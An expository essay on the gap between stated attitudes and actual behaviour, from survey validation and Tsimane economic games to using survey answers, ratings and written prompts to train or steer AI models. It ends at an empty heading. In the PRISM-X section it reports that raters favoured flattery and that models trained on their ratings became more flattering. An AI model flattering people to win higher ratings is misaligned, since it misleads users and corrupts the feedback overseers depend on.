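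The most accurate format showed respondents two applicants side by side, and its estimates came within about 2 percentage points, on average, of the effects in the real votes. If coming from a particular country had lowered support for applicants by 20 points at the ballot, an error of that size would put the survey estimate at 18 or 22 points. The estimates measure what made voters prefer one applicant to another, so their accuracy does not show that a survey could have predicted how many applicants would be accepted.

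Alain Cohn and colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public counters in 40 countries, then recorded whether the employee emailed the owner. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* (David Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with survey answers from those countries. Employees contacted the owner more often in countries where more people said that most others can be trusted, or that moral duties extend beyond family and friends.

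The question about trust may work partly because it asks about other people, so respondents have no need to make themselves look good. The result compares national averages, so it does not show that a clerk who trusts strangers is more likely to return a wallet. The record of conduct was also incomplete, because it counted only whether employees emailed the owner. When Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China for *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023), they also checked whether employees had kept the wallets safe for collection. Many who never emailed had done so, and by this measure the Chinese employees looked far more honest.

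Stephen Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies of whether people's attitudes predict what they later do, and found an average correlation of 0.38. If half of a group favours an act and half the group goes on to do it, a correlation of 0.38 means 69% of those in favour do it, compared with 31% of the rest. Eight of the studies varied how closely the question matched the act. The correlation was 0.54 when the two matched and 0.13 when they did not, a difference much like the one Davidson and Jaccard found with the contraceptive pill. Attitudes also predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them or had direct experience of the subject.

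Bernard and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Russell Weigel and Lee Newman combined several acts into one index, which raised the correlation between behaviour and attitudes to 0.62. They object that this still leaves 62% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, and that most natural scientists would reject such an instrument. But earlier in the same review they accept that two different things may be only weakly related, and object only when a measurement is weakly related to what it is supposed to measure. Attitudes and acts are different things. A woman may accurately report that she wants to recycle but not do it because she lives miles from the nearest bin.

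### The attitudinal fallacy

In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan argued that many of their colleagues ignore this difference. They called inferring what people do in real situations from what they tell a researcher the "attitudinal fallacy", and cited both LaPiere's hotels and Pager and Quillian's employers. They attributed the mismatch less to lying than to the way interviews work. In their view, people work out what to do with others in a particular setting, but an interviewer takes one person out of that setting and asks for a general account. They thought ethnographers, who stay and watch, were much better placed to explain action.

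Stephen Vaisey's reply, *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014), defended the use of surveys and interviews alongside other methods. He thought Jerolmack and Khan had overemphasized cases in which words and deeds disagree. In an earlier study of American teenagers, he had found that how they said they would decide between right and wrong predicted their behaviour more than two years later. The teenagers reported the later behaviour themselves, which weakens this evidence. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that relied on people's own reports of what they did, probably in part because people try to be consistent.

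Karen Cerulo, in *Reassessing the Problem* (2014), also thought the relation between attitudes and action was more complicated than Jerolmack and Khan allowed. In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014), Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler argued that interviews should not be judged only by whether attitudes match behaviour. An interviewer can learn how people rank one another and what kind of life they imagine for themselves, which an observer might not discover in years of watching. Many of the middle-class Californians Swidler interviewed about love scoffed at Hollywood romance but fell back on its ideas when they talked about marriage. She had to interview them to find this contradiction, because it was between things they said.

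Lamont and Swidler are right that interviews have other uses, but this does not help a researcher who wants to know what people do. The Swiss study looks like the best answer to Jerolmack and Khan on that question, but it damages their argument less than it seems to, because a Swiss voter read a short description of a stranger and marked a ballot in private, which is very nearly what a survey respondent does. LaPiere's clerks, by contrast, had two people standing in front of them. Jerolmack and Khan's warning applies most strongly when other people's presence can change what someone does, and much less when the act resembles filling in a form.

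Observing people also has limits. Malinowski lived among the Trobrianders but still had to learn about clan incest from what they told him. An ethnographer can follow only a few people at a time, and might need a long time to learn how often someone attends church.

### When asking works

Asking people what they would do works best when the question closely resembles the situation the researcher cares about. If the real decision is a choice between two people, the survey should offer the same choice, with the same information. The Milwaukee survey asked only about Chad, without offering a choice between him and someone else.

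People report past events more completely when the events were recent or important. In health research that Bernard and colleagues review, people reported every illness from the previous week. For illnesses two weeks back, they reported 86% of those that had restricted their activities or needed medical attention, but only 48% of the others. In a review of how people list their friends and contacts, Brewer (2000) concludes that prompting for more names and interviewing people again improve recall slightly to moderately.

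People also need to have known the answer. Community leaders in rural Mexico correctly agreed on when their town got electricity, but they disagreed widely on what percentage of local people ate eggs. Thomas Weisner and colleagues observed children and found that they described their own role more accurately than other people's. The children's answers agreed with the observer's about 80% of the time when they were asked whether they were looking after anyone, but a little under 50% of the time when they were asked who was looking after them.

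A researcher can also make the unflattering answer easier to give. In Britain, 21% of people said they had attended church when asked the American question about the last seven days. When Gallup instead asked what they had done at the weekend and listed church among options such as watching television and taking a walk, 14% chose church. Actual attendance was about 10%. The list let a churchgoer who had stayed at home pick something else without having to deny going to church.

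Even a good question needs checking. The British Post Office asked 2,000 customers to keep a diary of their phone calls for two weeks and monitored the lines of 354 of them. People who made few calls tended to record too many, while people who made a lot recorded too few. A sample like this is enough for a researcher to estimate the error for that question and correct the other diaries. But the correction has to be updated from time to time. A correction based on the 1972 San Francisco survey would have greatly overestimated how many Catholics there attended Mass in 1996.

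## Experimental games and daily life among the Tsimane

Researchers can check reported churchgoing against a headcount, but there is no similar count of generosity. Economists and anthropologists often measure it with games in which they give people real money and watch what they do with it. The results are therefore conduct rather than self-report. But a visiting researcher sets up the situation, and people may behave quite differently on an ordinary day.

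In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. The Ultimatum Game starts the same way, but the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. The Third-Party Punishment Game adds a bystander to the Dictator Game. The bystander also receives some money and can spend part of it to reduce what the first player takes home.

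Players usually don't learn who their partners are. A gift to an anonymous partner cannot repay a favour or improve the giver's reputation, so many researchers treat it as a measure of how much the giver cares about other people. If they are right, someone who gives a lot in the game should also be more likely to share food or help with communal work.

### A well, a feast and other people's beer

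Gurven and Winking (2008), in *Collective Action in Action*, tested this among the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. In Cosincho, a village of about 215 people, 71 adults played the Dictator Game in late 2002, and 67 of them then played the Ultimatum Game. In Fátima, a larger village with a Catholic mission, 73 adults played the Third-Party Punishment Game in June 2003. In each game the first player had 20 bolivianos to divide, about $2.75 or roughly a day's wage. Each bystander in Fátima had 10 bolivianos, and the first player lost three bolivianos for every one the bystander spent on punishment.

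Offers were low by international standards. Gurven's *The Tsimane' Rarely Punish* reports averages of 26% in both Cosincho games and 20% in Fátima. Nobody rejected an actual offer in the Ultimatum Game, and 12 of the 33 second players said they would accept an offer of nothing.

From July 2002 to June 2003, researchers also visited families in Cosincho for three hours at a time and noted every half hour what everyone was doing. They recorded who was visiting whom, who was drinking beer at whose house, and who had caught or grown the food people were eating. From these notes, Gurven and Winking calculated how much of a person's food went to people outside the immediate family, how much time the person spent visiting, and how many people from outside the family were usually around. They also counted how many guests a household served with beer and how often each person drank at someone else's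 house.

The research team got a better test of public spirit when it bought concrete to finish an abandoned well. The village chief went from house to house and asked all the men to help. Over nine workdays, 19 of the 41 eligible men turned up at least once. In Fátima, a week after the game, a visiting priest announced a feast and urged everyone to bring food. Only 10 of the 85 households brought food or helped, but adults from 34 ate.

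Gurven and Winking made 20 comparisons between these records and the games. They used both the size of people's offers and the lowest offer each person would accept, since cooperative people might be less tolerant of stinginess. Days worked on the well had a correlation of −0.21 with Dictator Game offers and 0.14 with Ultimatum Game offers, but with only 18 men to compare, neither figure differs reliably from zero. Visiting, company, serving beer and helping with the feast did not predict offers either. The lowest acceptable offer was unrelated to anything they had recorded.

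They did find two associations. Among the 14 people whose food sharing they could measure, those who gave away more food made higher offers in the Ultimatum Game. People who often drank other people's beer gave less in the Dictator Game, with a correlation of −0.33. Both results failed a stricter test that allowed for the number of comparisons, so they are weak evidence that the games identified the village's freeloaders. At the looser threshold, chance alone would produce about two in 20 comparisons.

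### Noise or circumstances

The samples may have been too small to detect some real associations. Gurven and Winking calculated that they would have detected about 19 of the 20 associations if the true correlations had all been 0.6, about 13 if they had been 0.4, and only 5 if they had been 0.2. Their results are good evidence against strong relationships, but not against weak ones.

Noisy measurements make even a strong relationship look weak. The standard formula is

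observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the daily record)

where reliability is the correlation a measure would have with itself if researchers took it twice. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (2026) cites reliabilities for economic games of about 0.6 over six weeks and 0.36 over four months. If a game has a reliability of 0.36 and a record of food sharing has one of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.21. Gurven and Winking would probably have missed it.

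The Tsimane games may have been at least this unreliable. Twelve people divided money in Cosincho in both 2000 and 2002, and Gurven found no correlation between their offers in the two years. Eight gave less the second time, three gave more and one gave the same. The sample is very small, and some people may really have become more or less generous in two years. Either way, a single game would have been a poor basis for ranking them.

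The daily records have their own problems. The researchers had collected them for other purposes, and some are doubtful measures of generosity. A man who often visits his neighbours may just enjoy company or want food.

Gurven and Winking think that noise is only part of the explanation, and that what people stand to gain or lose and who is watching matter more than any stable trait of generosity. For example, none of the 14 men who lived near the main river worked on the well, which they would have had to walk at least 20 minutes to use. That is enough to explain why they stayed at home, without knowing anything about their characters. Sharing beer and sharing money also differ in practical ways. A household that has brewed strong beer can expect visitors, who will often stay until it is gone, whereas cash is easy to hide.

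Their best evidence for this view is that the daily records were mostly uncorrelated. Of the 15 possible pairs of measures, only one was clearly correlated. After allowing for how far away they lived, men who worked more on the well came from households that served more beer. Someone who shared a lot of food was not noticeably more likely to do anything else on the list. If there is no general tendency to be generous in daily life, no game could have measured it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because noise could also have hidden real correlations.

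Players also had different ideas of what the games were about. When Gurven interviewed some of them, players said in 7 of 19 answers that the game resembled nothing in their daily lives. Others thought of gifts of fish and meat, of loggers who had failed to pay for timber, or of river merchants "who offer low because they can". Two equally kind players may offer different amounts if one sees the game as a gift of fish and the other sees it as a deal with a merchant.

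The Tsimane do punish people in daily life, even though players in the games accepted low offers. After one man's hunting partner left him out of several meat distributions, the man refused to hunt or share with his partner until the partner changed. When another man's affair came to light, his wife's male relatives beat him. More often, people gossip about an offender or avoid him. Gurven thinks that players accepted low offers because a low offer broke no rule. When he asked how people should divide various goods, they commonly replied that you can give what you want.

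### What nine villages thought was right

Games may still reveal something about a village even if they cannot rank the people in it, because averaging over 20 or more players cancels much of the noise in individual choices. Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture sometimes matters*, ran the Dictator Game in nine other Tsimane villages, with 211 people dividing the money. The average offer ranged from 28% in Jerusalem to 51% in Chacal. Age, schooling, trade and the need for money did not account for the differences between villages. Still, most of the variation in offers was between people in the same village, and the village a player lived in explained only about 10% of it.

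The researchers also asked what the right offer would be, using the Tsimane word *ruijsis*, which means appropriate behaviour. They then paid players for correctly guessing the most common offer in their village. They therefore had a stated norm, an expectation about other people and a record of what players did for the same decision. The relationship among the three varied between villages, as the figures for four of them show.

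| Village | Average offer | Average offer that residents called right | Average guess at the most common offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Campo Bello | 36% | 43% | 23% |
| La Cruz | 50% | 33% | 32% |
| Chacal | 51% | 63% | 38% |

Residents generally had some idea of local practice. In six of the nine villages, their guesses matched their own village's offers better than those of most other villages, though guesses were too pessimistic in eight of the nine. Practice was also often close to the stated norm. In five of the eight villages with data on what people called right, these answers did not differ significantly from what people gave. Two exceptions were La Cruz, where people gave more than their neighbours called right, and Chacal, where they gave less.

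Players then repeated the game knowing that the researchers would announce their names and offers afterwards. The average offer rose only from 41% to 45%, and 27% of players gave less than they had in private. Practice may have affected the public round, which always came second, but there is little sign of the kind of gap that public opinion produced in the Trobriands.

Players' views of what was fair helped to predict their offers, but differences between villages remained after allowing for those views. Gurven and colleagues suspect that the games picked up passing "moods", which a drinking party or a quarrel could change, and they do not claim that each village has its own fixed norm of fairness. A survey of gifts and labour in 37 Tsimane villages, by Victoria Reyes-García and colleagues in 2006, gives some evidence that villages also differ outside the games. A person's village explained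 21% of the variation in what people contributed to other households, and individual characteristics explained 8%.

But nobody compared the offers in the nine villages with observed sharing, and other cases suggest that the two can diverge even for whole groups. The Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania both share food widely but play the Ultimatum Game very differently from each other. People in the Tsimane village of Cachuela visited, worked together and shared more than people in other villages, yet in 1999 they contributed the least in a game in which players pay into a common fund. Two years later the village split up after a violent quarrel. Perhaps the low contributions reflected a distrust that observers missed. Gurven and Winking present the case as a warning against explaining game results after the fact, and one village cannot show whether the game or the observers gave the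 more accurate picture.

### Tests in London and Barcelona

Researchers have since run similar tests on larger groups. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, to play seven games. On another day, a research assistant waited outside the laboratory and asked participants for help as they left. Depending on the week, he asked them to help with two boxes, lend him a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes and 70% lent their phones, but only 33% gave to the environmental charity.

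Only one of 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside them was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Each person faced only one of the five requests, so the groups had only 44 to 73 people. But the correlations were about as likely to be negative as positive, and their average was 0.03, according to *Variability in repeated economic games*. Small samples alone would not bring the average so close to zero.

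The published version of *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) added a review of earlier studies, in which the average correlation was 0.14. If half of all players are generous in a game and half of all players later donate to charity, this means that 57% of the generous players donate, compared with 43% of the others. This is weaker than the correlation of 0.38 that Kraus found between attitudes and behaviour. Choices made for real money do not seem to predict conduct better than stated attitudes do, although the two reviews covered very different behaviours.

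Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, found that a game could predict behavior much better if it resembled the situation outside the lab. Different groups of participants at a university in Barcelona played different versions of the Dictator Game. A few days later, as they crossed a campus square carrying €15, a woman with a bucket asked them to give to a charity.

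| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Standard game, with another participant as recipient | 0.21 |
| A charity as recipient | 0.18 |
| A charity as recipient, and players earn the money first | 0.58 |
| The same, but players hand coins to a collector at the door | 0.65 |

The largest improvement came when players had to earn the money by typing strings of characters. When the money was a gift from the researchers, people who gave nothing in the square had given a charity almost €2 on average. This fits Gurven and Winking's point that a windfall from a foreign foundation differs from meat that a man has spent all day hunting.

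The last version of the game, though, was almost the same as the act it was supposed to predict. Students who gave coins to one collector gave coins to another a few days later. Some may have wanted to be consistent, which would raise the correlation without changing how much people gave on average. None of the four versions predicted who would look at an email about volunteering. Donating in the square didn't either, since its correlation with interest in volunteering was 0.02 among 366 people. An accurate forecast of play, which a language model might produce, would therefore be a poor guide to what the players do elsewhere. Lottery choices given to an AI agent as evidence of what someone wants also need to be checked against what people do outside the experiment.

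The Barcelona results also help with the question left open in Cosincho. If single acts of generosity were mostly noise, no game could have reached a correlation of 0.65 with one donation, so circumstances must matter a good deal. But noise matters too. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), the same two researchers had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts over 14 days. The games correlated weakly with any single act, but substantially better with many acts combined. The participants reconstructed their own days, so this is partly a correlation between games and self-reports. Testing whether it also holds for what people did would require observing them directly over two weeks, using visits like the three-hour ones in Cosincho.

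## Surveys, ratings and written instructions as training data for AI

Watching people for months, as researchers did in Cosincho, is slow and expensive. Researchers who want an AI model to reflect a country's values more often start from a survey. They often use the World Values Survey, which has collected opinions on politics, religion, ethics and other subjects since 1981. Its latest wave covers 66 countries, with more than 1,000 respondents in each.

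Some researchers use these answers to score a model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had models state their answer to each question as percentages, such as 31% for the first option and 4% for the second. They compared these with the percentages of a country's respondents who had chosen each option. Their score for a question is

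1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

where the distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 0.86.

A score in the high eighties is not much evidence that a model represents anybody, because a model can score that high without using any information about a country. Suppose that 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of a country's people choose the four options of a question. A model that puts 25% on every option has 15% of its answers one step too low and 15% one step too high, so it scores 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.90. Real answers are often more lopsided, which would lower that score.

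Other researchers use the answers to tune a model, which means training it further. They write a short description of a respondent, add a survey question, and train the model to give the respondent's answer. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, described people by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used descriptions of about 60 words that also covered religion, trust in others and attachment to tradition. One describes a traditional, trusting, 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia. Ziaei tuned most of the models on 100,000 such answers and tested them on questions not in the training data.

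### Whether the answers reflect behaviour

A large sample cannot ensure that survey answers match what people do, though Liu and colleagues write that having more than 1,000 respondents per country ensures that the data "reflects real human behavior to some extent". A larger sample reduces the error from happening to pick unusual people. If 40% of 1,000 respondents give some answer, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 respondents it is about 1. But if 40% of Americans say they went to church last week and only half of them went, a bigger poll will only give a more precise estimate of how many say they went.

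Liu and colleagues also dropped questions that required actual experience, which were the closest to conduct, and kept 144 that ask for opinions. Zhang and colleagues kept a question about how often people attend religious services, but the answers are self-reports. They cite Kroeber and Kluckhohn for the premise that culture consists of patterns of behaviour, but they measure culture with questionnaire answers.

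Still, it is defensible to say that answers to some survey questions reflect behavior to some extent. Countries where more people said they trusted others also had higher return rates in the lost-wallet experiment, and the World Values Survey includes a question about trust. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote survey items as dilemmas, for example turning a question about the importance of religion into a decision about workplace policy. People's direct answers predicted their choices in the dilemmas for most of the values tested. Because those choices were also hypothetical, they show that people answer consistently, not that they act on their answers. The wallet experiment is better evidence, but it supports only the few survey questions that researchers compared with its results.

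### Losing the people who disagree

A model trained on a survey can lose much of what the survey records, even about opinion. Suppose that of 100 people who fit the same description, 60 would agree with a statement and 40 would disagree. A model that answers in those proportions will match a randomly chosen person's answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always agrees will match 60%. Researchers who choose the model with the most exact matches will therefore choose the one that never gives the minority's answer.

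Ziaei's results are similar. The best tuned model matched 57.9% of respondents' answers. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question, without reading the descriptions, would have matched 52.6%, and giving everyone their own country's most common answer would have matched 63.2%. Ziaei also compared the standard deviation of the model's answers, a measure of how widely they vary, with that of real answers from the same country. Overall, the best model's answers varied half as much as the real ones. The figure was between 70% and 87% for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria.

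The first stage of assistant training reduced the variation in one model's answers more than survey tuning did. Answers from Llama 3.1, one base model in the test, varied more than people's, at 122% of the human figure. The first stage, in which the model learned to imitate good answers, cut this to 59% and raised exact matches by less than one percentage point. Survey tuning then cut the figure for a later version of the same model from 64% to 50%. Adding randomness to how the tuned model picked its answers did not restore the variation.

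Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries, on a scale where 0 means that all the answers were the same. Real respondents scored 37.9. The six models scored between 17 and 32 before tuning and below 11 after it, although all six got better at matching individual respondents. On religious attendance, which had seven answer options, the tuned models heavily favored the one that 39% of people had chosen. These models were small, but Ziaei's best model, which was at least about eight times as large, also lost variation. Such a model has learned something close to Linton's culture construct, a summary of what is typical.

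A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how people's answers to different questions go together. Someone who wants religion to have a bigger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured how strongly such answers were correlated, among people and among repeated runs of a model. Of the models, Mistral came closest to Americans' average answers, but its correlations were less like Americans' than those of any country in the study, including Iran and China. When the program sampled from the model's likely answers, Mistral was about as far from the American averages as one Western country is from another, but when the program always took the most likely next word, Mistral was further from them than Iran was.

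Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to any use of survey statistics to test whether a model fits a culture. What a group regards as its culture often has little to do with the class and education categories that researchers use to sort survey respondents. Portuguese people enjoy fado music, for example, whatever their schooling. This is a fair objection to calling survey scores a measure of culture, but it matters less to a developer who only wants to know how opinion on divorce divides in Portugal.

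### What people say they want and what they rate highly

Developers who want to know how an assistant should behave can ask people directly or have them rate answers. The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, contains both kinds of data from the same people. Participants first used sliders to say how important it was to them that an AI's responses be factual, safe, creative and so on. Each then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered the participant's opening message in each conversation, and the participant rated every one of these answers from 1 to 100.

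*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these responses from 21 models, along with the stated priorities of the 1,396 people who rated them. The paper calls the ratings "revealed" preferences. The word could mislead, because a rating is a verbal judgement and not a record of how anyone lives. Any gap between the priorities and the ratings is therefore a gap between two things people said, like the one Swidler found in her interviews about love.

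Chen and colleagues first examined which features of a response were associated with high ratings, comparing only answers to the same message and controlling for the model that wrote them. The strongest was length, which the survey had not asked about. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Responses with lists and headings scored about 2 points higher, and those with refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", scored about 2 points lower. Cautious phrases made practically no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

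These results show that people care less about safety than they claim only if counting warnings is a good way to measure safety. A response can be safe without containing any warnings, and participants did not see responses with more warnings as safer. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each of seven qualities in three ways. The table shows the three measures for "factual and informative" and the average result for all seven qualities.

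| Measure | How it worked for "factual and informative" | Extra points, average of seven qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Text count | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Weighted features | Twelve features of the text, weighted by how well they predicted what other participants perceived | 0.33 |
| Reputation | How factual other participants had found the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

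The last column shows roughly how many extra points a response one standard deviation higher on a quality received from people who had put that quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities. When qualities were measured by text counts, people's priorities were unrelated to their ratings. When they were measured by the models' reputations, people who cared more about a quality favoured the models that others thought were strong on it.

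The text counts were mostly poor measures. Participants found longer responses noticeably more factual, but not responses full of numbers and names. Reputation is a better measure, but part of its advantage may come just from averaging many judgements, which reduces noise. The seven reputations were also very similar, since people usually found the same models helpful and factual. Chen and colleagues checked for this by pairing each priority with the reputation for a different quality, and the relationship disappeared. So the priorities seem to mean something specific, but 0.85 points is small on a 100-point scale, and much less than people gave for length.

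### Asking for shorter answers

After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words. Chen and colleagues used a program to find requests about length in these comments, and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter responses and 24% for longer ones. People who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave less credit for length. The fitted model implies that someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation would give about 6 points less for each standard deviation of length, enough to cancel the usual bonus, but this is an extrapolation because hardly anybody did so. The relationship was weaker but still held when they counted only requests from earlier conversations. The relative priorities people had set with the sliders did not predict this preference.

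The program found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader found, and roughly a quarter of its flags were mistakes. So the real link between what people ask for and what they reward may be stronger or weaker than these figures suggest.

Participants also said why they preferred their favourite response. Their reasons closely matched their ratings of it. Those who said they chose a response for being informative, for example, had also rated it as informative. The reasons had very little to do with the response's length or layout, but longer responses seemed more informative to people. A developer who read only the reasons would conclude that raters reward information, and might not notice that the model was learning to write more.

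Written instructions are harder to use when they are about something less concrete than length. All 1,500 people who completed the PRISM survey wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these responses by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of people, and no other value was requested by more than a quarter. But some of them meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should follow experts, and others that it should be willing to give unpopular views. Someone who wants expert opinion and someone who wants unpopular opinion may rate the same answer about vaccines very differently, though both say they want the truth. Two people who coded a sample of the responses agreed only moderately, so the 49% is approximate.

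Many of the instructions also had conditions, with people distinguishing between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. A choice between two answers cannot record such conditions. For example, a rater who picks a plain answer over a joke has not indicated whether jokes would be welcome on another occasion.

### How much personal data helps

If people want different things, a developer might train a model for each of them. Chen and colleagues tested how much personal information helps predict which of two responses someone will rate higher. A model trained on everyone's ratings got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding what a person had written in comments on other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information did better. Adding people's stated priorities made no detectable difference, and adding demographic details such as age made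 the predictions slightly worse. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

The statistical analysis found stable differences in what people prefer, especially in how much they reward length. But when Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated that person's preferences from each, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, and ratings also varied with the subject. Chen and colleagues used simulated data to show that, with so few conversations, the estimates would be expected to match this poorly even when the differences are real.

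Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, put personal training to a direct test. They invited participants back about two years later, and 530 people in 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary model. A second was the same model trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, and a third was trained on them in a way that also learned each person's own preferences. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. When people picked their favourite opening response, they chose the four as follows:

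| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% |
| Training on everybody's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings. After full conversations, participants rated the personally trained model only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the one trained on everyone's ratings. The model did worse with a written description than without one, mostly because it wrote shorter responses when given one. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. Participants also favored flattery, and both trained models had become more flattering.

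When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it looks, because people like to be consistent with their own earlier statements. Nearly half edited the text, mostly in small ways. Asking them to write new instructions before showing them the old ones would have been a harder test.

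PRISM-X also recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The model people rated highest was also the one they hypothetically offered to pay most for in 72% of cases. But it came top on the behavioural measures in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance among four models. Writing a lot to a model is an ambiguous sign, since people may do it because they are enjoying the conversation or because the model keeps misunderstanding them. Even so, people's ratings were a poor guide to how they used the models within the same one-hour session.

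### Thirteen lotteries or a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with choices that had consequences. They asked American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times. Participants then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent, with their earlier choices shown on the screen. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices. Any of these new choices, or a choice an AI agent made on their behalf, could determine a cash bonus, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

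Ellis and Huang set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents for each of 267 people. One agent received the person's 13 earlier choices and the other received the prompt, and both had to predict the person's new choices.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
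| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Much of the accuracy came from preferences that most people share, such as taking the lottery that is better in every respect. Information about the person added 6 points when given as a prompt and 9 when given as earlier choices. Two difficult choices helped as much as the prompt. Two easy ones raised the agent's accuracy only to 68%, because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

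The prompts that Claude wrote did about as well as the raw choices, so the useful information can be put into words. People's own prompts left much of it out. They averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's, and used words like "highest" and "chance" where Claude's used "expected value". But Claude had worked from the choices themselves, so its success doesn't show that people could have written such a prompt with a little more effort. The result also didn't hold for GPT-5.4, which reached only 71% when it both wrote the prompts and made the predictions.

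Choices helped most for people whose preferences are hard to state as a rule. A person may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair of options is the first with every chance divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of risk, a person who picks the smaller prize in the first pair should also pick it in the second, but many people switch. The two agents did about equally well for participants who never switched, and the advantage of using choices was about six points larger for those who switched at every opportunity.

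Participants could not reliably tell which method would be more accurate for them. Before making their new choices, they had to decide whether an agent should act on their earlier choices or on their prompt. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the method that turned out to be more accurate, which is not reliably better than chance. Those who picked the prompt expected it to be the more accurate method, but on average it was less accurate than their earlier choices.

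The experiment favours past choices over instructions because the agents had to predict more lottery choices, and past lottery choices are a good guide to those. A person's instructions might do better in a new situation, where no record of past choices exists. The scoring also assumes that people wanted what they chose. If someone writes "never gamble for a small gain" and then gambles for one three times, an agent that followed the instruction is marked wrong three times, even though the person might have preferred the agent's choices.

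### Answers that change within days

Ratings and choices are also poor evidence if the same person would give different ones next week. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. The descriptions covered eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking. The study had five sessions, up to three days apart, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Of the participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions.

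On average, people gave something other than their usual answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time. The figure was lowest when nearly all the facts favoured one patient and higher when they were evenly balanced. If someone gives a different answer 20% of the time for no discoverable reason, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong about one answer in five. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For the least stable people, the error rate also tended to rise with time after training.

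Some of the changes may have been improvements. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should use their later answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. The choices fit both explanations.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out what kinds of answers raters have given before combining thousands of them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) Some raters have no opinion and answer because the form requires it. Others form an opinion on the spot, and would have formed a different one if the wording or order had changed. Others have a firm opinion about something different from what other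 raters are judging, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many ratings are sound, especially when one answer is plainly better.

They then tested what happens if a developer discards the least consistent raters, and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. But in the kidney study, the people who took more facts into account were also less consistent. A developer who kept only consistent raters would tend to keep those who decide by one or two considerations, and a model trained on their answers would treat hard cases as simpler than many people think they are.

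### What better questions could mend

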